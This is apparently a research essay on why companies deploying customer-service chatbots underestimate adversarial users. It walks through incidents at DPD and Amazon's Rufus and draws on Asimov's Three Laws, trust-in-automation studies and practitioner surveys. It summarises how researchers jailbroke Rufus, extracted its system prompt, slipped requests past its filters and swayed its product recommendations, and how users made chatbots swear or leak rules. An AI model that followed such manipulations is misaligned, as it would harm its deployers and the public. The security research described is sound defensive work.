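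DPD's explanation and Beauchamp's are compatible. An update may have removed a restriction, or brought in a new model without one, and a frustrated customer may then have been the first to notice. DPD did not say what the update had changed. But if the chatbot's good record went back "a number of years", part of it probably came from older, more limited software, since ChatGPT had existed for only 14 months. A chatbot that picks its answers from a prepared list can't compose a rude poem about its owner, however hard a customer tries. DPD could have learned very little about the new system from years without an incident on one like that.

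DPD also appears to have overlooked how its own service affected its customers. Beauchamp became an adversarial user during the conversation because the chatbot could not help him, whereas a deployer may imagine that such users arrive with bad intentions. Grosse and Ebert's survey suggests that users commonly react this way to a refusal. Most people who contact a delivery company have a problem with a parcel, so the company should expect them to be impatient.

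### Rufus, 2024 to 2026

Amazon launched Rufus, an assistant in its shopping app and website, in 2024 and renamed it Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. In spring 2026 the business magazine Fast Company used it as its main evidence that people can turn shop chatbots to other purposes. The article describes a series of failures that it dates to late 2025 and early 2026. It says the assistant refused to help with an item of clothing but then listed shops selling dangerous chemicals, and that it advised minors on how to buy alcohol. The research behind those two examples is from the summer of 2024 and differs somewhat from the article's account.

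The clothing example comes from *Bad Rufus* (Dror and Lanyado, July 2024), published by Lasso Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. Dror and Lanyado had seen a post about Rufus answering questions unrelated to shopping and decided to try it themselves. They first asked, without using any trick, how to make a simple firebomb. Rufus explained in detail and suggested where to buy the materials.

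Amazon had blocked some dangerous requests, because Rufus refused when the researchers asked where to buy acid. When they added a harmless item of clothing to the request, it declined to help with the clothing and listed shops that sold acid. In another test, its written reply refused to help with a robbery, but links to suitable products appeared underneath. The part of the system that refused evidently did not control the part that suggested products. Dror and Lanyado attribute such results to the way Amazon had combined its guardrails with retrieval, the component that looks up material for the model to use. Amazon had apparently not prepared for requests that were only partly dangerous, or for the rest of the page contradicting a refusal.

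The researchers then obtained Rufus's system prompt and security instructions with a few simple questions. After that, Rufus answered some requests it had blocked before.

The alcohol example comes from *Amazon Rufus AI* (2024) by Tenable, another security company. Tenable reported its jailbreak to Amazon on 20 August 2024, and Amazon replied that it had already identified the problem internally. Amazon updated Rufus while Tenable's research continued, but the jailbreak still worked, and Tenable found new ways to exploit it. Both companies gain customers when they publicise such flaws, but Amazon's acknowledgement makes Tenable's central claim credible.

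Tenable also raised the possibility of attacks by sellers, whom a shop might not think of as users. Rufus draws on product descriptions and customer reviews, so a seller could hide instructions in them to try to make it favour a brand. Tenable got Rufus to recommend Pepsi over Coca-Cola as a healthier choice, but did not plant anything on Amazon's pages, because that could have harmed real customers and broken Amazon's terms. The result shows that Rufus's recommendations could be swayed, but not whether a seller could have done it through a review.

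The evidence from 2026 is milder. *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that a user got Rufus to answer a technical question about robotics. When the outlet tested Rufus, it immediately compared two computer chip designs, began an answer about the AI market but cut it off, and resisted the outlet's other attempts. The outlet reported no harmful answers, and one reader objected in the comments that comparing chips is a reasonable question for a shopping assistant.

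Two more of Fast Company's points are weaker than they appear. It presented Rufus's use of Anthropic's Claude as something users had discovered, but Amazon itself lists Claude Sonnet among the models behind Rufus, along with its own Nova. Fast Company also wrote, citing Lasso, that the exploit was running up "hefty processing costs", but Dror and Lanyado had warned only that such misuse can lead to these costs, and gave no measurement.

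Amazon responded to at least some reports. According to Mozilla, it updated its filters and tightened its checks after researchers at 0Din, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems, reported another weakness. Each repair closed the gap that somebody had pointed out. But by August 2024 Amazon was no longer overlooking the jailbreak, since it told Tenable that month that it already knew about it.

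### Two viral stories that were probably false

In March 2026 a story spread that Pepper, the customer-service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would write software for anyone who asked. Soon after, people made the same claim about McDonald's and a chatbot called Grimace, and advised others to stop paying for Claude. According to Fast Company, the McDonald's story drew 1.6 million views, a figure from a summary by Grok, another chatbot.

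Chipotle's denial is fairly strong. Sally Evans, who manages its external communications, told the technology publication CIO that someone had faked the image with photo-editing software, and that Pepper does not use generative AI and cannot write code. She made the claim about Pepper under her own name, and a former supplier or employee could expose it if it were false. The McDonald's denial is weaker because it comes from an unnamed source, who told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit. McDonald's had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, the posts all used the same image as proof. If the trick had worked, some of the many people who saw the story would probably have tried it and posted their own results.

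Both stories were believable because White had obtained much the same thing from a car dealer's chatbot in 2023. Anyone can edit a screenshot, and even a genuine one may leave out earlier messages in which the user told the chatbot what to say. A screenshot also doesn't show how many attempts failed. A sceptic who tries to repeat the trick may be too late, as The Autopian was when it found the dealers' chatbots locked down and could not confirm the screenshots.

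There is better evidence for the five main incidents. Tay's output was public, and Microsoft apologised for it. Microsoft also confirmed that Bing Chat's leaked instructions were genuine, and DPD confirmed that the swearing chatbot was its own. Horwitz conceded that people had made his product do silly things, and he let a reporter see logs. For Rufus, there are two independent sets of tests and an acknowledgement from Amazon.

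### Deployers that had no incident

These five incidents are well documented, but they are a biased sample. A deployer that anticipated adversarial users and stopped them would have no failure to report, so the cases can't show what share of deployers overlook such users. They also can't show that better planning would have prevented the failures, because other companies may have planned just as badly and been lucky.

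Fullpath's customers are an example of such luck. Horwitz estimated that several hundred dealers used his company's chatbot. Some other dealerships had similar trouble after the Watsonville posts spread, but most never made the news. They had all bought the same product, so Watsonville's bad publicity probably had less to do with its preparations than with White happening to browse its website.

Failures that are funny and easy to share are also overrepresented in the record. A user who gets a chatbot to write a rude poem wants an audience, but one who talks it into a refund he isn't owed has good reason to keep quiet, and so does the company if it finds out. Many of the costliest cases may therefore be missing. Honest accounts of how companies prepared may be missing too, since most of what is known comes from companies explaining themselves during an embarrassment.

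Systematic tests avoid part of this problem, because researchers who try every system on a list also count the ones that resist. Most of the commercial applications that Liu and colleagues attacked were vulnerable, so the famous cases are unlikely to have been rare exceptions. But such tests can show only that a defence failed, not whether anyone at the company had expected the attack. The incidents remain better evidence on that question, despite their faults.

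### What the oversights have in common

The deployers tended to judge adversarial users by how common they were. Microsoft told Bing's users that most of them would not run into the problem, and later described long chats as "atypical use cases". Horwitz wrote that real shoppers do not behave that way. Both were probably right about the great majority, but the share of adversarial users can rise quickly. At Watsonville, one man's curiosity led to thousands of attempts within days, because each success that people shared attracted more people to try. A deployer that finds almost no attacks in its ordinary traffic has therefore learned little about how many to expect in the days after one succeeds.

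Deployers also assumed that adversaries and customers were different people. White and Beauchamp were both customers, and Bing's users had joined a waiting list to try the product. This overlap may help explain why Grosse and Ebert found no trait that predicted who would try to trick a system. At Larkfield, the same customer may ask about a parcel on Monday and, if it still hasn't come by Thursday, try to make the assistant say that the shop is useless.

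Deployers who had prepared for hostile requests had mostly prepared for particular ones. Microsoft had anticipated many abuses of Tay, Bing Chat had a rule against revealing its rules, and Rufus would not help someone who simply asked for acid. Users got past all of these defences by asking for something slightly different or by asking in a different way. Listing requests is much easier than deciding what a chatbot must never be able to cause, whatever anyone types. Fullpath may have come closest to setting such limits, if Horwitz is right that no confidential data leaked and that its disclaimers covered prices.

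Deployers also overlooked the people other than the user who might see the output. Tay's remarks were public from the start, but the other systems felt like a private exchange between a company and one person. A company that sees it that way will ask whether that person gets a good answer. Beauchamp was delighted with his poem, so no measure of customer satisfaction would have warned DPD about the damage, which came from the million or so people who read the poem afterwards.

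Some of the remedies were quick and simple, which suggests that the deployers mainly hadn't thought of them, rather than lacked the technology. Microsoft limited the length of chats within two weeks of launch, and Fullpath's chatbots were refusing most questions unrelated to cars within about a day. But the remedies look easier in hindsight than they were. Microsoft's limit annoyed people who had done nothing wrong, and the company soon began to relax it.

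Amazon's case fits this explanation least well. Amazon had more money and expertise than any car dealer, and it had filters. By its own account, it had also found the jailbreak before Tenable reported it, but the jailbreak still worked when Tenable published its findings.

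## Where does the expectation that AI obeys come from?

A deployer that writes "discuss only customers' orders" in a system prompt, and makes no other preparation, expects the model to obey. That expectation could come from science fiction, from experience with ordinary software, or from a general tendency to trust machines. Ordinary software is the most plausible source, because a system prompt looks much like a list of commands. Fiction is a weaker explanation, because its most famous obedient robots often cause trouble by obeying. Psychologists have measured trust in machines, but in the people who use them rather than the organisations that deploy them.

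### Asimov's robots

The best-known obedient machines in fiction are the robots of the American writer Isaac Asimov. He set out the Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround", a short story published in March 1942. The first law says that a robot may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The second says that it must obey human orders unless they would break the first law. The third says that it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other two. Most of Asimov's robots cannot bypass these laws, and organisations that deploy AI systems would like their system prompts to be similarly hard to bypass.

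The stories, however, are mostly about how the laws go wrong. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. One of them gives the order casually, and the manufacturer has strengthened this robot's drive to protect itself because it was expensive. The robot approaches until the danger near the pool outweighs the order, retreats until the order outweighs the danger, and ends up circling the pool. The engineers get it back only when one of them risks his life, so that the law against harm overrides the others. Nobody in the story is hostile. The robot fails because its rules conflict in a situation its makers had not considered, much like the conflict between training aims that Wei and colleagues described in language models eighty years later.

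In another story, "Little Lost Robot", people work near radiation that is safe for them in short doses but ruins robots' brains. The robots keep rushing in to save people who aren't in danger, so the humans in charge order some robots built without the duty to prevent harm, leaving only the ban on causing it. Asimov then points out that the shortened law would let a robot drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight, and then decide not to. A deployer whose guardrail keeps blocking honest customers is under similar pressure to weaken it, and may not notice what else it was preventing.

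Asimov came closest to the adversarial user in *The Naked Sun*, a 1957 detective novel set on Solaria, a planet where robots far outnumber people. A roboticist named Leebig tries to kill the planet's head of security by tricking the man's own robots into poisoning his drink. Leebig has also told a household robot to detach its arm and give it to a woman during a furious argument with her husband, and she kills him with it. None of the robots knows it is helping to harm someone. The detective, Elijah Baley, concludes that people have been misquoting the law against harm. A robot may do nothing that *to its knowledge* will harm someone, so a criminal could divide a murder among several robots by giving each a task that looks innocent.

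Leebig's robots fit the description of a confused deputy, the security term that David C of the NCSC applied to language models. They can reach the victim's glass and he can't, so he gets them to use their access for him. But his case differs from the incidents at DPD and the Watsonville car dealership. Leebig is an expert on robots' brains, whereas Ashley Beauchamp was a DPD customer waiting for a parcel. Asimov's robots would also have refused if they had known about the poison, while a language model may produce a harmful answer even when the request's purpose is obvious.

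Asimov's law of obedience requires a robot to obey orders from human beings, and it makes no distinction between the robot's owner and a passer-by. An assistant built on that law would have to write a rude poem about the company for any customer who asked, because the poem would injure nobody. It might also have to sell the customer a car for a dollar. A deployer wants an assistant that obeys the deployer and, on some matters, disobeys the customer. Such an assistant is harder to build than one that obeys everyone, and it is a less familiar idea.

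People may take reassurance from the stories, despite all the failures in them, because the laws became famous separately from the plots. In a 1986 interview, Asimov estimated that he had published at least 20 million words, and predicted that in a hundred years only the 60 words of the Three Laws would survive. Kanta Dihal, who researches stories about AI at Cambridge, describes a similar effect in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*. She finds it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report referred to the laws, which she calls a storytelling device: "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" The reference doesn't show that the Navy based any decision on them, though.

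### Servants and rebels

Asimov was reacting against an older plot, in which the machine turns on its maker. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report written with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, traces both faithful and rebellious machines through the history of fiction. Faithful mechanical servants go back to the golden attendants of the god Hephaestus in Homer's *Iliad*. The rebellion plot has recurred often since Čapek, including in the *Terminator* films and the television series *Westworld*. The report also describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring theme in films about AI.

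Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, both fictional and non-fictional, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfil one's desires | People no longer needing each other |
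| Power over others | AI turning against us |

Cave and Dihal argue that the idea of control connects each hope about AI with its matching fear. The adversarial user has no obvious place in this scheme. The nearest hope is power over others, since someone who gets a company's chatbot to insult the company gains a little power over that company. But the matching fear is of a machine that turns against people, whereas the problem at DPD was that the chatbot followed a customer's instructions.

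Some stories do feature a machine that a stranger can manipulate by talking to it. In "The Changeling", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, Captain Kirk defeats a murderous space probe by convincing it that it has made mistakes, after which it destroys itself. The audience is on Kirk's side, and probably few viewers wondered what the probe's builder should have done about people like him. Such plots seem to be rarer than plots about obedience or revolt, but Cave and Dihal's categories can't confirm this because they are based on the hopes and fears in each work rather than its plot.

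It is less clear what the public takes from all this. Several years before ChatGPT was released, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal showed a representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK eight short statements about AI, each describing a hope or a fear, and reported the results in *Scary Robots*. The statement closest to a story of obedience was that AI might make daily life easier because "we could ask computers to do more tasks for us". In the sample, 53 per cent had come across this idea in the media or in conversation, and 48 per cent thought it likely to come true. Fewer had come across the idea that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us (44 per cent) or thought that likely (30 per cent).

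So both ideas were familiar, and more people expected the helpful machine. But the survey is a weak test of the two plots. Cave and colleagues labelled the statement about powerful computers "Uprising", though a computer can become powerful without disobeying anyone. None of the eight statements described a person misusing somebody else's AI, so we can't tell from the answers whether people had thought of it. We also can't tell whether the ideas came from fiction. Asked to describe AI in their own words, a quarter of the 622 people who answered mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned a film, series or other fiction, which Cave and colleagues considered too few to draw conclusions from.

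Other surveys suggest that many people have encountered AI in films. According to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of attitudes in eight countries, only 19 per cent of people in a 2016 CBS News survey had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey it cites, 58 per cent got information about AI from films, television and social media, though that figure doesn't separate the three.

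The fears people name have not changed much since chatbots arrived. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) lists the fears of 330 people chosen to represent the US population. Fewer jobs came up 144 times, irresponsible use of AI (by countries or businesses, for example) 66 times, and AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times. No theme on the list concerns members of the public who trick an organisation's AI. The list includes only themes that at least ten participants raised, so a few may still have mentioned it. Participants were also asked about AI in general, and may have had larger worries than someone tricking a shop's chatbot.

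Deployers who learned what to expect of AI from films would probably expect revolt at least as much as obedience, so fiction can't easily explain a confident belief that AI does as its owner says. Fiction could, however, draw deployers' attention to the AI and away from its users. Someone who worries about a machine with bad intentions may be satisfied when the chatbot is polite and eager to help, even though an adversarial user can exploit that eagerness.

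### System prompts and program code

Asimov later wrote that his laws of robotics were "obvious from the start" and applied to every tool people use. A tool must be safe, it must do its job unless that would hurt the user, and it must not fall apart. If he was right, people learned to expect obedience from robots by using tools rather than from his stories, and the tool most like a chatbot is ordinary software.

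Suppose that before Larkfield had an assistant, its customers could look up their orders on a web page. The program behind the page compared the customer number on the order with the one on the logged-in account. It showed the order if they matched and an error message if they differed. A customer couldn't change the result by arguing. If he typed a plea into the order field, he got an error, and the same input would produce the same error the next day. Once a programmer had written the check correctly, the manager could stop thinking about it.

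Now the manager enters "Discuss only customers' orders" in the new assistant's settings. Like the old check, the sentence states a rule, but it only makes a refusal more likely. The model interprets what counts as discussing an order anew with each message. When the manager saves the sentence and asks about the weather, the assistant politely refuses, so she could naturally conclude that the rule is now in force.

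This difference makes a successful trial stronger evidence about the old program than about the assistant. If the old program refuses to show someone else's order, it will probably refuse for every other such order, because it runs the same comparison each time. When the assistant declines to discuss the weather, the manager learns how it responds to that question in that wording, but not how it will respond to someone who says bad weather has delayed his parcel and asks for a poem about it.

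Some signs suggest that deployers do make this mistake, but none is conclusive. Bing Chat's system prompt described its rules as permanent, which nobody would need to write into a conventional program. DPD blamed its chatbot's swearing on an error after a system update, which is how companies talk about conventional software, where someone can find a fault and remove it. But a company may use such language out of habit or for public relations. The people who wrote Bing's prompt may also have known that it was weak and included the rule anyway because it took no effort.

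Experience with software, however, should lead deployers to expect adversarial users. Anyone who has built a web form has probably heard that some visitors will type hostile things into it, such as SQL injection attacks. That experience may not prepare them for a defence that states exactly the right rule and still fails. Treating a prompt as code therefore explains why deployers would trust its rules too much, but not why they would forget that attackers exist. They seem more likely to forget this when the person who wrote the prompt has never built a web form. System prompts are written in ordinary language, so that person can be someone in marketing or customer service.

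### An early warning from outside

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled that ten years earlier people had dismissed worries about AI by saying that "AIs only do what they're programmed to do". He thought the argument had been weak then and could no longer be defended. He pointed out that OpenAI had never programmed its chatbot to make racist remarks or explain how to steal a car, but users had got it to do both. He concluded that the world's leading AI companies could not control their AIs.

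Alexander drew partly on an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. Redwood had to find and penalise about 6,000 wrong responses to halve the rate of new ones. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again. If that pattern continued, 24,000 corrections would cut the failure rate to a sixteenth of the original, and no number would cut it to zero. By contrast, a programmer who corrects a faulty comparison, like the one on Larkfield's order page, fixes it for every customer at once.

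He also doubted that all the corrections would improve the model, because OpenAI wanted answers that were helpful, true and inoffensive, and these aims could conflict. A model penalised for unhelpful answers may make something up, and one penalised for false answers may say something offensive but true. Developers have made a good deal of progress since then, and that model is long obsolete, but they still face a trade-off between refusing too much and refusing too little.

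He also thought OpenAI might in time reach the usual standard of computer security, where only Israel's intelligence service "and a few obsessives" could break in and everyone else would use the product as intended. But Grosse and Ebert later found that trying to get past a refusal was common among ordinary users.

Alexander credited OpenAI, a developer, with "a truly remarkable amount of effort" to prevent the failures. By his account, the company did not assume that its model would obey. He suspected that it had released the chatbot partly so that the public would find the weaknesses for free. Some developers have since been open about how little control they have, at least over future systems. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, quotes two OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2023 that nobody had a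 solution for controlling an AI much smarter than people. That is a different and larger problem than controlling a parcel company's chatbot. Still, deployers who read what developers wrote are unlikely to have got the idea of a fully obedient model from them.

### Trust in machines

The third explanation is that people trust machines by default, regardless of what they have read or programmed. Psychologists have several names for versions of this idea.

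Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) proposed a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that automated systems hardly ever make mistakes. In their experiments, students judged whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from either an automated or a human aid. The students said they rated the automated aid more highly, but they were more likely to disregard its help than a person's. The researchers suggested that someone who expects near-perfection from a machine notices and remembers each of its errors, whereas everybody expects occasional human error. High trust based on this expectation is therefore easily lost when the machine makes mistakes.

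In a follow-up, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that students lost trust in even a reliable aid after they saw it make errors, unless someone had explained why it might err. The explanation raised their trust even when the aid didn't deserve it. The second result may be more useful to a deployer, because a company that hears "the update caused it" after an embarrassing failure may feel reassured before anyone has shown that the model would behave differently next time.

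S. Shyam Sundar, who studies how people respond to media technology, introduced the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. Sundar and Kim (2019) tested it on 160 people booking a flight through an online agent. Participants were more willing to give their credit-card details to an agent presented as a machine than to one presented as a human. Those who already agreed strongly with the rule of thumb disclosed more to the machine than those who didn't, but the two groups did not differ in what they disclosed to the human.

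The setting of the airline experiment is close to that of a deployed chatbot, and a deployer might also believe that a machine will keep a secret if told to because it has no reason to gossip. Most of the models that Serpa and colleagues tested revealed a code they had been instructed to protect. But the people in the airline experiment were passengers, so it doesn't show whether an airline's managers reason the same way when they decide what a chatbot may see.

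Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) call a preference for advice from algorithms "algorithm appreciation". In one experiment, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then change their guess. They moved further towards the advice if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. But people who made forecasts for a living relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy. If managers resemble these professionals, they may be more sceptical of a new system than the public is.

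Researchers have also found the opposite tendency in the public. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. The findings are compatible if trust starts high and drops sharply after a visible error, as Dzindolet and colleagues would predict. In that case, a deployer's trust would be highest when it had seen only a demonstration without errors.

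All this work is about whether people think a machine is accurate or safe, not whether they think it obeys. An adversarial user can exploit a very accurate model, as GPT-4's answers to encoded requests showed. A manager rightly impressed by how well an assistant understands customers could conclude that it must understand her rules equally well, but it may understand them and still let a user persuade it to break them.

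### From beliefs to decisions

None of these studies shows that the belief that machines obey shaped a decision to deploy one. Cave and Dihal argue that perceptions of AI can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate it, and the Royal Society report takes a similar view, but neither measured this effect on deployers. The experiments tested students, passengers and people guessing weights, and the surveys asked the general public about AI in the abstract. No participant was responsible for a chatbot or had to decide whether to delay its launch to improve its defences.

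The incidents are closer to such decisions, but the evidence from them is mixed. Fullpath would have had little reason to add disclaimers if it had believed that its chatbot would always follow instructions. Microsoft gave Bing Chat firm rules but also warned users to expect surprises and mistakes. These deployers seem to have believed that their models would usually obey and that the exceptions would be few or harmless. That belief is more reasonable than expecting perfect obedience, and it may be harder to correct because it is true on most days.

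A deployer can also stop believing in obedience and keep its chatbot running, as Amazon did with Rufus once it knew about the jailbreak.

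## What do practitioners know about these attacks?

In early studies, from 2020 to 2023, most of the people questioned who build and secure AI systems knew little about attacks on those systems, and many doubted that anyone would attempt one. The studies mostly covered attacks other than the kind a user types into a chatbot. Security specialists have since become much more aware of users who attack chatbots this way, and one widely used list now ranks prompt injection as the top risk to applications built on language models. More organisations also say they check AI tools before deploying them, but it isn't clear how many of those checks consider adversarial users.

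The early studies covered adversarial machine learning, which at the time mainly meant four attacks. Against a spam filter, for example, an attacker could insert misleading examples during training (poisoning) or word a spam message so that the filter lets it through (evasion). The attacker could also copy the filter by sending it many messages and recording how it classifies them (model stealing), or work out whether a particular email was among its training examples (membership inference). Evasion is the closest of these to a jailbreak, because the attacker only has to choose what to send.

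### Reliance on suppliers

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations on behalf of Microsoft, where they all worked. At each one they spoke to the developer who led model building and the person responsible for securing the computer systems, who were sometimes the same person. These organisations should have been among the best informed about the attacks, since 18 had more than 1,000 employees and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking, health care and cybersecurity.

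Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important to the business, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst worried more about fraudulent emails and malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

Kumar and colleagues report in one place that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to protect their models, and in another that 22 of 25 did. The first figure may also count three government organisations that did not answer the question satisfactorily. Both figures are nearly 90%.

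Many of the security analysts assumed that well-known libraries for building models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, were secure against these attacks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the analysts carried this assumption over from conventional software, where they expected a company like Google or Facebook to have tested whatever it published. Some organisations also left the problem to their suppliers. Ten of the 28 organisations rented machine learning as an online service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply "these robust algorithms and platforms".

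Organisations that deploy chatbots now normally rent the model, so far more of them could make the same assumption. For a shop like Larkfield, it would be only partly right, because the developer's safety training doesn't cover the shop's own rules.

The researchers also asked which single attack would affect each organisation most. Poisoning was the most common answer, with ten votes, while evasion got two. Kumar and colleagues thought the fame of Tay might explain why so many chose poisoning. One financial technology company said it was worried about inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay".

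Nobody chose reprogramming, in which an attacker gets a model to do a different job from the one its owner intended. A typical example at the time was getting a program built to tell cats from dogs to recognise digits instead. Three years later Chris White did much the same thing when he got a car dealer's chatbot to write a computer program simply by asking. Since each respondent could name only one attack, some may have worried about reprogramming without choosing it. But the answers suggest that Tay had drawn attention to one kind of attack more than to the range of things users might try.

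### Doubts about the attacker

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees to learn how they pictured these threats. In interviews of about 40 minutes, they had each person draw the system they worked on and show where someone might attack it. Nine of the 14 participants who described their education had a PhD. Bieringer and colleagues date the interviews to 2019 but also say that the pandemic forced the interviews online, so the year is probably a mistake.

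Five of the 15 practitioners did not mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers raised them. Four thought someone else, such as a client or another team, was responsible for dealing with such threats. Seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability, and one of them struggled to imagine "what an attacker might gain".

That question makes sense for a thief, but Grosse and Ebert later found that many adversarial users want amusement. A practitioner who looks for a profitable attack on a parcel company's chatbot may not find one, and may conclude that the chatbot is safe from someone like Ashley Beauchamp.

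The same people took it for granted that ordinary security threats were real. One participant worried that somebody might intercept the passwords to the company's servers, and he apparently protected the servers without first seeing a password stolen. But when he considered that people might upload unsuitable pictures to the company's community feature, or try to get around something, he said that "we have not observed that much yet" and that it wasn't really a concern.

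Some participants also confused attacks on a model with break-ins. When asked about evasion, one said an attacker would have to know how the company deployed its system and "which keys we use". Evasion doesn't require a key, because the attacker sends an input the same way as everyone else. A company that makes this mistake could protect its servers well and still overlook what people type into its chatbot.

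Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners may have worried little because harmful attacks really were rare. However, a participant from a cybersecurity company had seen many criminals exploit gaps in AI systems for fraud, probably without knowing the technique had an academic name. Another, who worked on language software, said the company could not use much generated text "because of potential adversarial behavior". So at least one small company had foreseen the problem before ChatGPT existed and had limited its product because of it.

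### Importance without knowledge

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports on an online survey of 83 practitioners, most of them in Europe, conducted in the second half of 2020. The survey described four attacks in a few words each, so that respondents could recognise an attack without knowing its name, but 24 per cent had heard of none of them.

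Sixty-five per cent of respondents called the security of their models important or very important, but they knew no more about it than the rest. Boenisch and colleagues suspect that some gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since the introduction had announced the subject. Academic degrees and company size made no significant difference to awareness, but experience and type of work did. People who developed their own models or tools scored higher than those who only applied existing ones. Most chatbot deployers today only apply existing models, if they work with models at all.

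Practitioners may also put function before security. Boenisch and colleagues cite earlier studies by Naiakshina and colleagues in which computer science students did this, but took significantly more security measures when explicitly asked to. Students who knew about good practice did not always follow it.

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for 90 minutes each. They recruited them through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and did not mention security in the advertisement because surveys about security tend to attract people interested in it. Nearly half of the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

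Many participants had taken security courses at work, but these covered topics like passwords and fraudulent emails, and none covered attacks on models. One participant considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Three had studied the attacks at university and could name at least one threat, but none could describe a concrete defence. Others had heard of the attacks only by chance, from a podcast or on social media.

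Only one participant, a data scientist working on military intelligence, recalled an assigned task that took such attacks into account. He said his team saw them "all the time" and had to convince its own data suppliers that they were real.

### Who worries and who prepares

The largest of these studies, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 139 practitioners in at least 26 countries. The team recruited them largely through online communities for people who work with machine learning. Kathrin Grosse, who led the study, later worked with Ebert on the survey of UK chatbot users.

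Of the 139 respondents, 24 (17 per cent) said someone had got around an AI system at their organisation. Only five of their descriptions matched a known attack on machine learning, and some of those may have been accidents. About half of all respondents thought an attack in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, while 17 per cent thought it was likely or very likely.

Some of the cases resemble the chatbot incidents. One respondent wrote that job seekers "spam to optimize their strategy for job search". Another had seen users post different comments to see which set off the abuse and spam filters, then share what they learned. People did much the same at Watsonville after White posted his screenshots. None of these users needed to know anything about how the models worked.

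Grosse and colleagues also looked for factors that predicted how many of seven protective measures an organisation had in place. The measures were fairly general, and included documentation and incident response plans. Organisations had more of them if someone had already got around their systems, if the respondent expected an attack, or if they were further along with AI, for example with models in use for several years. Size made no significant difference. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, a company that has just launched its first one and never had any trouble will tend to be the least prepared.

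The 40 respondents who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about specific attacks and reported more protective measures. Teaching people about attacks may get them to prepare, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to learn about attacks. Grosse and colleagues compare this problem to the chicken and the egg.

Respondents could also explain in their own words why an attack was irrelevant to them. For evasion, 11 said an attacker could not access the data the model would read, 10 said it did not apply to their use of AI, and 7 doubted anyone would try. The first reason is often a good one. For example, a stranger will find it hard to mislead a model that reads only a company's own sales records. But that reason does not hold for an organisation whose chatbot is open to the public, and the incidents since 2016 make the third reason hard to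 defend as well.

### What has changed since ChatGPT

These studies are now mostly out of date as a measure of what specialists know. Kumar and colleagues complained in 2020 that security staff had no shared catalogue of attacks on models. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has since produced one for applications built on language models. The list's 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first (*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, 2026). The same paper cites Microsoft's security response centre, which calls indirect prompt injection one of the most common techniques in real incidents.

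A deployer that looks up the main risks to its chatbot will therefore find this one quickly. In 2023, by contrast, Mink and colleagues' participants had to rely mostly on research papers, which several found hard to understand. But the list is evidence only of what security specialists know, and a manager who has never thought of her chatbot as a security matter has no reason to look for such a list.

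The most recent study of practitioners supports this concern only weakly. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung et al., February 2026) reports a ten-minute survey of 12 professionals. The researchers recruited them through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's alumni, so some of the answers may be much older than the paper. Respondents who had studied or worked in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, but a background in machine learning showed no significant link with concern.

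That result would matter if it held up, because companies often give AI projects to people who know about AI. But ten of the 12 people had worked with machine learning, leaving only two for comparison. The link between machine learning experience and concern also fell just short of statistical significance, so one or two different answers might have changed the finding.

Kakkad and colleagues recruited 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University who were all enthusiastic about security or hacking contests. Nine had learned about attacking websites from such contests, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning. The students then tried two new puzzles. In one, they had to send misleading messages to a bakery's chatbot until it confused one product with another. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security.

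The two groups answered different questions, so the study is less of a comparison than its title suggests. The bakery puzzle also deals with poisoning, in which the attacker changes what the chatbot learns. Beauchamp got DPD's chatbot to swear without retraining it. One of the professionals came closer to his case with a suggestion to hire people to break the system or "try using it in unintended ways".

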